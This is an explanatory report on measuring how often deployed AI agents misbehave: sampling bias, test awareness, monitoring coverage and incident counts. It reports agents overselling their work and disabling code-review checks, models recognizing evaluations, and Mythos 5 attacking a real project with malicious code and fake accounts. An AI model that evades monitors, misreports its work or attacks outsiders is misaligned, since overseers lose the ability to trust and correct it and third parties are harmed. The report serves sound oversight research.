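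This rate is also per reply, while the fleet example counts sessions. If a session has ten replies, a rate of 0.26% per reply means that at most 2.6% of sessions contain a false claim. The share would be lower if false claims tend to occur in the same sessions.

### The cost of an old, donated sample

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat. Its chats are old, dating from 2023 and 2024, and its users are self-selected, having agreed to let researchers publish their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models and compared the results with the live rates.

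Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Both sets of forecasts used replays and the same grading procedure, so most of the gap probably comes from the conversations themselves. If a fault occurred 100 times per 100,000 replies, a typical underestimate would be about 57 from the private data and 41 from WildChat. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

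That is a fairly modest loss, considering that the chats were at least a year older than the models. But the test doesn't separate the effect of the conversations' age from the effect of the kind of people who donated them. WildChat users were also using ChatGPT, so the match could be worse for another company's models or for agents with tools.

An outside auditor usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues withheld it from the grader, the average error on the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The replays therefore still gave at least rough estimates for these categories without the reasoning.

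### Misbehavior in donated coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public record of AI agents at work, with almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories (shared stores of a project's code). The programmers had installed a logging tool from the company Entire.io and chosen to publish their logs. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

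In August 2026 the research group Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which measured two faults in about 5,000 SWE-chat sessions and 3,700 sessions from Transluce's own staff. *Overselling* means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the record supports. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. In one case, an agent switched off the requirement that a human reviewer approve its code, merged the code into the main version, and switched the requirement back on.

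An AI judge, Anthropic's Opus 5, assessed each session using detailed rules. It marked a case as severe if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant. A second model then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. This matters because false alarms can easily inflate the measured rate of a rare fault.

| Fault | Donated SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
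|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The same judge applied the same rules to both groups, so the gap must come mainly from differences between the sessions. The 3,700 sessions from Transluce's staff included at most one severe case of monitor evasion. If those staff had been the instrumented few and the SWE-chat programmers the rest of the fleet, the usual calculation for a random sample would have put the upper limit on the fleet's rate at little more than 0.1%. The rate among the SWE-chat programmers was 1.9%.

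Part of the explanation is that many sessions include no required review for an agent to evade. One SWE-chat user, whose sessions had explicit rules for code review, accounts for 41 severe cases, almost half of the total. Without those cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. That is below the 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.3% that would apply if the roughly 5,000 sessions were independent. Recording the share of sessions that contain a required check across a fleet would let a developer separate how often agents could misbehave from how often they do.

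Transluce warns against using the figures to compare models, because different people chose different models for different work. The judge found monitor evasion in 6% of sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 and 16% with its successor, Opus 4.6. That could mean the newer model is more prone to evasion, or that programmers with strict review rules had switched to it. The sample for Opus 4.5 is also small, at 168 sessions. A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks, as a replay does.

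### How alike sessions from one project are

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 5,785 sessions from an earlier collection of SWE-chat and 14,789 that other programmers had published using a different logging tool. They looked for moments when a user objected to what the agent had done. Their AI extractor first reported 29,896 such episodes, but a second pass rejected almost half as unsupported by the evidence. Human reviewers confirmed 93% of a sample of the rest.

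When a session contained an episode, the next session in the same repository also contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. If the overall rate is stable, the difference between these percentages equals the correlation between neighboring sessions, about 0.18. That is much higher than the within-deployment correlation of 0.05 assumed for the invented fleet. At 0.18, 100 transcripts from each of 200 deployments would provide as much information as about 1,050 independent sessions, rather than 3,400. Neighboring sessions may be unusually alike because an unsolved problem can carry over from one to the next, so the correlation between any two sessions in a repository is probably lower.

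The mix of faults also varied with how people used the agents. Command-line agents, to which users tend to delegate larger tasks, broke an explicit instruction in 49% of episodes, compared with 32% for agents built into a code editor. Faulty code made up 8% of episodes on the command line and 23% in editors. Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the setting may not be the cause.

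Their method misses some kinds of fault more often than others. Users often complain when an agent ignores an instruction, but many fix small bugs themselves without mentioning them in the conversation, so bugs look rarer than they are. The share of episodes with a false status report rose over 15 months while the overall rate of episodes fell, so the larger share doesn't show that false reports became more common.

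These studies give very different rates for roughly the fault that worries the invented developer:

| Study | Sessions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | ChatGPT, filtered | Claims unfinished work is finished | 0.26% of replies |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Transluce's staff | Overstates how complete or well tested the work is | 5.7% of sessions |
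| Tang and colleagues | Published by programmers | False status report that the user disputes | About 18 episodes per 100 sessions |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | SWE-chat | Overstates how complete or well tested the work is | 34.7% of sessions |

Differences in definitions and units account for some of the spread, but even with both held fixed, the rates for the two groups of programmers in the Transluce study differ by a factor of six. A developer that applied a published rate to its own fleet could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

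### Sessions that never reach the sample

SWE-chat's logging tool publishes a session only when the programmer saves code from it. Sessions in which the programmer gives up and discards the agent's work are never published, so the worst sessions are the least likely to appear. Baumann and colleagues used an AI judge to rate success from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They calculated that if the missing sessions had all scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9 with 10% of all sessions missing and to 51.2 with 30% missing, though nobody knows the true percentage.

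The group of donors also changes. Between the April and September 2026 releases of SWE-chat, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85% to 69%. The share of agent-written code that programmers kept rose from 44% to 59%. The agents may have improved, or the newer donors may use them differently. Either way, someone who applied the April figure to the larger group would have underestimated the share kept by 15 percentage points.

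### Samples that a developer draws from its own traffic

A developer can sample its own traffic without relying on volunteers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from the company's public API and separate samples of Claude Code use, including one of 500,000 sessions. The API traffic comes from thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. It can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but they cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

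Sampling by tool call gives busy agents more weight. Suppose one coding deployment makes 200 calls per session and nine other deployments make five calls per session. If all ten handle the same number of sessions, the coding deployment is 10% of the deployments but produces 82% of the calls. Dividing each call's weight by the number of calls in its session would correct this, but that requires knowing where sessions begin and end. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, but the share of deployments that do this work could be much smaller.

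Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the calls were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of sessions with at least one such action could be very different. If every session had 50 calls, that share would be about a third if irreversible calls occurred independently, but only 0.8% if they were concentrated in sessions made up of nothing else.

Privacy rules also prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data to check how Claude had sorted the calls by risk and purpose. To protect customers, the map of risks leaves out any group of actions that too few of them performed, so it would not show a leak caused by one clinic's broken email tool. The study probably also overstates the danger, since Anthropic believes that many of the calls that looked like data theft came from people testing the model.

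Anthropic found in its own sample that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The donated sample in SWE-chat showed the opposite, with Claude Code asking in about 3% of turns and users interrupting in about 4% to 5%. The typical turn in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds, compared with 45 in Anthropic's sample. Selection is one possible reason. The two studies also cover mostly different months, and they may not count a stop in the same way.

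In a later study, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions per person. With so few, clustering would reduce precision only slightly, even if one person's sessions were as similar as neighboring sessions in Tang and colleagues' repositories. SWE-chat has about 25 sessions per repository, so its 18,000 sessions contain much less information than 18,000 independent sessions would.

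### How much traffic developers monitor

Companies that monitor their agents rarely publish how much of the traffic they cover. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, examines the monitoring of agents that AI companies use for their own work. AI monitors review the agents' transcripts afterward and pass suspicious ones to people. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about such monitoring. It asks companies to report the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment.

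OpenAI has said that less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents is outside its monitor's coverage, according to IT Brief, a technology news site. The gap is mainly in custom-built or local setups. If the same share of deployments in the invented fleet were unmonitored, that would be up to ten of the 10,000. They could change the share of deployments with a fault by no more than 0.1 percentage points. But a rare leak caused by an unusual local setup would be among those ten, and monitoring the other 9,990 would not reveal it.

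High coverage is also a poor measure of how much misbehavior the monitor catches. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but, as GovAI points out, not how many pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had noticed on their own. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only the obvious cases.

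## Whether being observed changes behavior

Even a monitor that covers nearly every session records only how agents behave while it is running. If instrumentation lowers the fault rate, the 200 instrumented deployments will have a lower rate than the other 9,800. Choosing the 200 at random doesn't prevent this, because the developer still instruments all of them. Suppose the fleet's true fault rate is 2.5%, and full logging with expert review cuts it by a quarter in the instrumented deployments. The experts would then find a rate of about 1.9%, and the usual confidence interval of 1.4% to 2.4% would exclude the true rate.

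### Who could react

The model, the operator (the company that runs the deployment) and the users could each react to instrumentation. A log that copies each session to another server adds nothing to the model's input, so the model can't react to it. Instrumentation that adds a notice to the system prompt or alters the format of a tool's results does change the input, and a scripted test task changes it even more. A model might also have learned in training that developers monitor their agents, but it would carry that expectation into all 10,000 deployments, so the expectation wouldn't make the instrumented deployments differ from the rest.

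People can react to a silent log if they know about it, and a contract will usually require the developer to tell the operator. The operator may then repair its tools or rewrite its instructions. Users who see a privacy notice may leave out personal details or take sensitive questions elsewhere. The model's behavior can then change because it receives different requests, even though nothing in them mentions the log.

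Some reactions to being observed are real improvements. If a clinic fixes its email tool because a reviewer found a leak, later findings are correct for that clinic but too favorable for clinics that nobody reviews. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of air-pollution monitors in China, found that introducing the monitors led officials to enforce existing rules more strictly against local firms, which reduced pollution.

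### Air quality on days without monitoring

The US Environmental Protection Agency uses ground monitors to check whether counties meet legal limits on particle pollution. Many monitors run only every sixth day because running them daily costs about twice as much, and the agency publishes the dates for the coming year. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days using satellite measurements of the air around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013.

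Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when recent pollution had been far below the limit.

Several checks point to the legal consequences as the cause of the gap. Zou found no gap at sites that monitor every day, and none at more than 800 sites that measure other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day cycle but with no legal limits to enforce. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared. Pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others, so the level on unmonitored days had been the normal one.

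Local governments seem to have contributed. They issue warnings on high-pollution days that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and these warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings. The operator of an AI fleet could similarly affect the results by asking its staff to be especially careful with the agent during a review.

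The gap was smaller with more frequent monitoring. At sites on a three-day cycle, it was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou found signs that some of those areas still reacted. Unannounced random dates would have made it harder to prepare for monitored days, but the agency had chosen a fixed schedule to avoid the administrative cost of a random one.

### Auditors in Gujarat and Volkswagen's engines

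A reaction of 1.6% would barely matter to the invented developer, since it would change a fault rate of 2.1% by only 0.03 percentage points. Other reactions have been far larger. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly chose some of the plants for new rules. They assigned those plants' auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit.

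The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The new audits were more accurate for the plants they covered, but those plants had also become cleaner than the ones still under the old system. Similarly, if an AI developer replaces operators' own reports with independent expert review, reported faults might rise because the reviewers are more honest, even as the true fault rate falls.

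Volkswagen's diesel cars are a more extreme case. Their software recognized the official laboratory test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the models with portable measuring equipment and found nitrogen oxide emissions of roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit. Both cars had passed the laboratory test, and repeating it would not have revealed the problem.

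How much an observed party changes its behavior probably depends on how much it has to lose and how directly it controls what inspectors measure. A county can only influence thousands of drivers and factories, whereas Volkswagen wrote the software that ran its engines. An AI operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, so in that respect it is more like Volkswagen.

### Whether models can recognize a test

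Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own earlier sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Depending on the group of traditional tests, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It also labeled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, mostly ones in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Most tests were recognizable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py".

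A model may recognize a test when asked without thinking about being tested during the task. In tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues also found reasoning about how the model's work would be checked in 62% to 76% of samples from the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. When the model answered replayed user conversations, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

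This is reassuring for silent logs of live sessions, which record real use. It is less reassuring when customers refuse instrumentation and the developer has to write test prompts to fill the gap. Even careful attempts to disguise a test can fail. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures.

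None of these figures measures how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Using readings of the model's internal activity, Anthropic found cases where awareness of a test shaped a particular choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the report contains almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

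### Two readings of a falling attack rate

In July 2026, during an AISI test of how well models could break into a simulated computer network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied this behavior with simulated tools, so that no model could harm anyone.

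They first replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. A developer that only questioned its agents about such situations would have judged this one too favorably.

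Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and outsiders the model could attack instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
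|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They were also much more likely to suspect that the task was a test of alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Training may have made the newer models better behaved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed, and the models' stated reasons fit this explanation. When the newer models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful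 or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles.

Alternatively, the newer models may have held back because they recognized the test. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 97% of runs, its measured attack rate is 0.3%, the same as for Mythos 5.1. In real use, where it would rarely suspect a test, the rate would be close to 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't separate the two explanations. The models' stated reasons don't settle the question, because a model that suspects a test might give the same ones.

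The replays of the original incident are a reason for caution under either reading. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the new scenarios, and GPT-5.5 never did, but all three frequently continued the original attack in the replays. Each replay began with the attack already under way, so it may be easier for a model to decline to start an attack than to stop one.

Believing that the surroundings are simulated may also make behavior worse. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked so often partly because it thought nobody real was involved, in which case its 32% would overstate the rate in real use. Anthropic investigated similar incidents of its own and, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased toward concluding that its targets were simulated. The error from awareness of testing may therefore go in either direction, so a developer can't apply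 a standard correction for it.

### Switching on instrumentation at random

To measure the reaction in its own fleet, the developer can choose 200 deployments at random, switch on the instrumentation, and compare cheap scores before and after in both groups. The estimated effect is

(change in average score in the 200) − (change in average score in the other 9,800)

Suppose the average score falls from 3.0% to 2.6% in the 200, while a model update raises it from 3.0% to 3.1% elsewhere. The estimated effect is −0.5 percentage points. The change in the 200 alone is only −0.4 points, because the update offset part of the reaction.

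The earlier scores also make the comparison more precise. If the standard deviation across deployments is 4 points for scores but only 2 for their changes over time, the standard error is 0.14 points instead of 0.28. The developer would then have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 points. It would be very unlikely to detect a reaction as small as the one Zou found, which would be about 0.05 points here. Even with half the fleet instrumented, the smallest effect it could detect about 80% of the time would be about 0.11 points.

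Some customers will refuse instrumentation. If 50 of the 200 do, the developer should still count them in the instrumented group, because leaving them out would bring back selection bias. The average effect over all 200 will be smaller than the effect on the 150 that accepted. Dividing that average by 0.75, the share that accepted, gives the effect on those 150, provided the request itself didn't change how the other 50 behaved.

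This design detects only reactions that change the score. If operators respond by telling their agents to write more cautious reports, the score may fall while the fault rate stays the same. If they start preparing weeks before the equipment is switched on, the "before" scores already include part of the reaction. Customers in the comparison group may also hear about the program and improve their own deployments, which would make the effect look smaller. All 10,000 deployments are scored, so the comparison shows only the additional effect of deep observation.

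The result also doesn't show whether the model, the users or the operators reacted. To isolate the model's reaction, the developer can replay recorded sessions with and without the notice or the altered tool. Any systematic difference must come from the model, because the users' messages are identical. This method misses reactions by users and operators, and it works only if the replay closely matches live conditions.

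### Equipment that records nothing

A third group of deployments could receive dummy equipment that looks the same to operators and users but stores no transcripts. Suppose the average score after a month is 3.1% with no equipment, 2.8% with the dummy equipment and 2.6% with the real equipment. The 0.3-point gap between no equipment and the dummy is the effect of believing someone is watching, plus any effect of altered tools on the model. The remaining 0.2 points reflect what people do with real records, such as repairing a fault a reviewer reported. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 0.2-point difference, the developer would need about 1,600 deployments in each of the two groups with equipment, using the same standard deviation of 2 points.

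The developer shouldn't tell customers that it is recording when it isn't. It could instead tell both groups that recording may be on or off, but people may react less when they know only that they might be recorded than when they know they are. Operators would also learn which equipment they had as soon as reviewers sent them a report, so the developer would have to hold back reports during the trial, except those about urgent problems. Since the dummy equipment provides no transcripts, experts couldn't check whether a lower score in that group meant fewer faults.

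Zou found no reaction around pollution monitors at sites without legal limits, where the monitors worked but nobody faced a penalty for the readings. A trial could likewise find no reaction if operators know that its results have no consequences. The same operators might still react strongly once a regulator used the findings to decide who could keep running an agent.

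## What incident reports add

Nobody reads full logs from the other 9,800 deployments, but an operator or customer there may notice when an agent causes harm and report it. An incident report describes when a single event happened, what went wrong and usually which system was involved, but rarely how many sessions went well. In the invented fleet, most reports come from operators, who send them to the developer. Most laws that require incident reports place the duty on developers. Journalists and victims reveal other cases.

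### Legal duties in late 2026

Four sets of rules matter most for developers of large models.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Uncertain until December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | In use |
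| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |

High-risk systems under the AI Act include those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines in the table are maximums. Under the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident.

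It is unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. Under the European Union's original timetable, it was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed many of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the delay as covering Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which would not include Article 73, in Chapter IX. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027.

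The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Act doesn't set reporting deadlines, but the voluntary code of practice does.

California's threshold is much higher. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

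- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

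According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 aligned New York's law with California's. A New York report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. The public may also file reports in both states.

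A false completion report would almost never meet any of these thresholds, so legally required reports are no help in measuring that fault. The deadlines generally run from the time a company learns of an incident, so they don't cover incidents that nobody notices. Outside researchers will see few of the reports because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public-records law, though the state must begin publishing anonymized annual summaries by January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

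### Voluntary collections

Two public databases collect incidents mainly from published accounts. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, relies on editors and outside submissions. It added 148 records between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against reading clusters in these records as measures of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backward through the local press. In the previous edition, Atherton described similar searches of news sources across the Balkans.

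The OECD uses language models to pick out AI incidents from the news. In early December 2026, its monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards (events that could have caused harm). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says these are probably only a subset of the true total. It also says the software adds articles to an event for four days, after which new coverage is likely to become a separate event.

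Duplicates can also appear on the same day. When one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a security test, the monitor created two records dated August 6, 2026. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* states that no damage occurred, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* states that the model altered the company's systems. The records evidently describe one intrusion, but a count of records would include it twice, once as harmless and once as harmful.

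The OECD also finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share could have fallen because AI has become safer, or because journalists now write more about AI companies' profits and products. It also does not account for how much people use AI.

### Why counts are not rates

The number of reports is the product of four things:

reports = use × incident rate × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported

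The number of incident reports can double in a year even as the agents become safer. This would happen if the number of sessions tripled, the incident rate per session halved, and the chance that someone notices an incident rose by a third, since 3 × ½ × 4/3 = 2.

Drug regulators rely partly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and many reactions are never reported. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared reports with a fuller count of reactions. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Each report represents about 17 reactions if 94% go unreported, between five and six at 82%, and 50 at 98%. A regulator that knew only the number of reports and assumed the median rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, even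 if its own system fell within that middle range.

US crash reports show how incident counts can mislead when some companies learn of more of their crashes than others do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver remains responsible. Some cars send crash data to their maker automatically. NHTSA warns that makers of other cars may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Suppose two makers' fleets each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. If one maker learns of 90 through automatic data and the other learns of 20 from its customers, the first maker's cars will appear to crash 4.5 times as often.

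NHTSA also notes that its counts are not adjusted for the number of vehicles on the road or the distance they travel, figures that the manufacturers hold. The counts for automated driving and driver assistance aren't comparable with each other either, because their reporting thresholds differ. An automated driving crash is reportable if it causes an injury or enough property damage, while NHTSA's current published rules cover a driver assistance crash only if it involves a death, a trip to the hospital, an inflated air bag, or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

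Changes to reporting rules can also alter crash counts. A May 2026 notice from NHTSA lists several, including a minimum amount of property damage for reporting less severe automated-driving crashes. Companies no longer have to report that they had no crashes in a month, which makes it harder to tell a month without crashes from a missing report.

An AI developer with good monitoring could face the same unfair comparison as the better-informed car maker. The 200 instrumented deployments in its own fleet might produce the most reports simply because their logs make incidents easy to find.

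### Calibrating reports with the instrumented deployments

The instrumented deployments can also show how many incidents go unreported. Suppose that in one month, experts reviewing the 200 instrumented deployments find 40 incidents in which an agent caused a real loss, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. Operators had reported four of them, or 10%. The whole fleet produced 300 reports that month. If operators everywhere report 10% of incidents, the fleet had about 3,000. If operators outside the 200 report only 5%, it had about 6,000.

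Four reports are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the share reported is about 3% to 24%, so the fleet's total could be between about 1,300 and 10,800.

A simpler estimate ignores the reports and scales up the 40 incidents found in 2% of the fleet to 2,000 in all, with a 95% interval of about 1,400 to 2,700. If the developer chose the 200 deployments at random, this is the better estimate. The report-based estimate of 3,000 is higher partly because the 200 produced only four reports, while 200 average deployments would have produced six. More than a quarter of random samples that size would produce four or fewer.

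Calibration is more useful when the 200 are volunteers. The simple estimate assumes that incidents are as common elsewhere as among the volunteers, whereas calibration assumes that operators elsewhere report the same share of their incidents. Volunteers with well-maintained tools might have fewer incidents but report the same share of them as other operators do. The simple estimate would then be too low, and calibration would correct it. If the volunteers also report a larger share of their incidents, both estimates will be too low.

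The developer should estimate separate reporting rates for serious and minor incidents if it has enough data. Suppose ten of the 40 incidents were serious, and operators reported three of the serious incidents but only one of the 30 minor ones. If 270 of the fleet's 300 reports concern serious incidents, they imply 900 serious incidents. The other 30 reports imply 900 minor ones, for a total of 1,800 instead of the 3,000 implied by a single combined rate. But the estimate for minor incidents relies on a single report, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

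Interviews with the operators would show how many of the other 36 incidents they missed and how many they noticed but didn't report. If they noticed ten of the 40 and reported four, they noticed 25% of the incidents and reported 40% of those. Better alerts would then probably help more than a simpler reporting form.

Instrumentation can also distort the calibration. If an operator learns of an incident from the expert reviewers and then reports it, the reporting share will look too high, so the developer should count only reports filed before the reviewers told anyone. Other operators may stop filing reports because they know the developer can already see their logs. That would make the share look too low and inflate the estimate for the fleet.

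### Estimating the total from two lists

This calibration is an example of capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count wild animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For incidents, let n₁ be the number on one list, n₂ the number on another, and m the number on both. The estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With 300 reported incidents, 40 found by reviewers and four on both lists, the estimate is 300 × 40 / 4 = 3,000, as before. This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. A common correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives about 2,500.

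The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. Thoroughly reviewing a random sample of deployments makes this roughly true, because every incident then has the same 2% chance of being on the reviewers' list, whether or not it was conspicuous enough for an operator to report.

The estimate is much less reliable when both lists depend on someone noticing the incident. Suppose the fleet has 1,000 conspicuous incidents and 2,000 hidden ones. Operators report 28% of the conspicuous incidents and 1% of the hidden ones, or 300 in all. Customers complain directly to the developer about 50% of the conspicuous incidents and 5% of the hidden ones, or 600 in all. If reports and complaints are otherwise unrelated, 141 incidents appear on both lists. The formula gives 300 × 600 / 141, or about 1,280, which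 is less than half the true total of 3,000.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw heavily on the news, so both would miss events that no journalist covers. The overlap between them would therefore give a poor estimate of the total number of AI incidents.

The opposite error occurs if being on one list keeps an incident off the other. An operator might decide not to file a report because the customer has already complained. The lists would then overlap too little, making the estimated total too high.

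The analyst also has to recognize when two records describe the same event. If the developer failed to match one of the four shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 3,000 to 4,000. Matching would be hard with records like the two on Meta, which differ on whether the model did any damage.

### Failures that the sample lacks

Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that don't occur in the instrumented deployments. For example, in 1998 US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against a severe stomach infection. About 10,000 infants had received it in trials, but there were too few cases of a dangerous bowel obstruction to link the condition to the vaccine. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the obstruction in vaccinated infants, and health authorities suspended the vaccine's use. Later studies put the risk at about one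 in 10,000, so the vaccine would be expected to cause only about one case in the trials. Researchers needed those studies to measure the risk, but they knew what to look for because of the reports.

In the invented fleet, reports are especially valuable from the 500 deployments that can make payments and whose customers all refused instrumentation. If the developer confirms 30 reported incidents there, it knows that those deployments had at least 30, which it could not have learned from other customers' logs. It still doesn't know their incident rate, because it can't measure what share of incidents these customers report. But it could search all its error codes for signs of the same fault, write test tasks that imitate the fault, and ask a few of these customers again for access.

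### Intrusions during security tests

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into real organizations during security tests. Most of these tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers.

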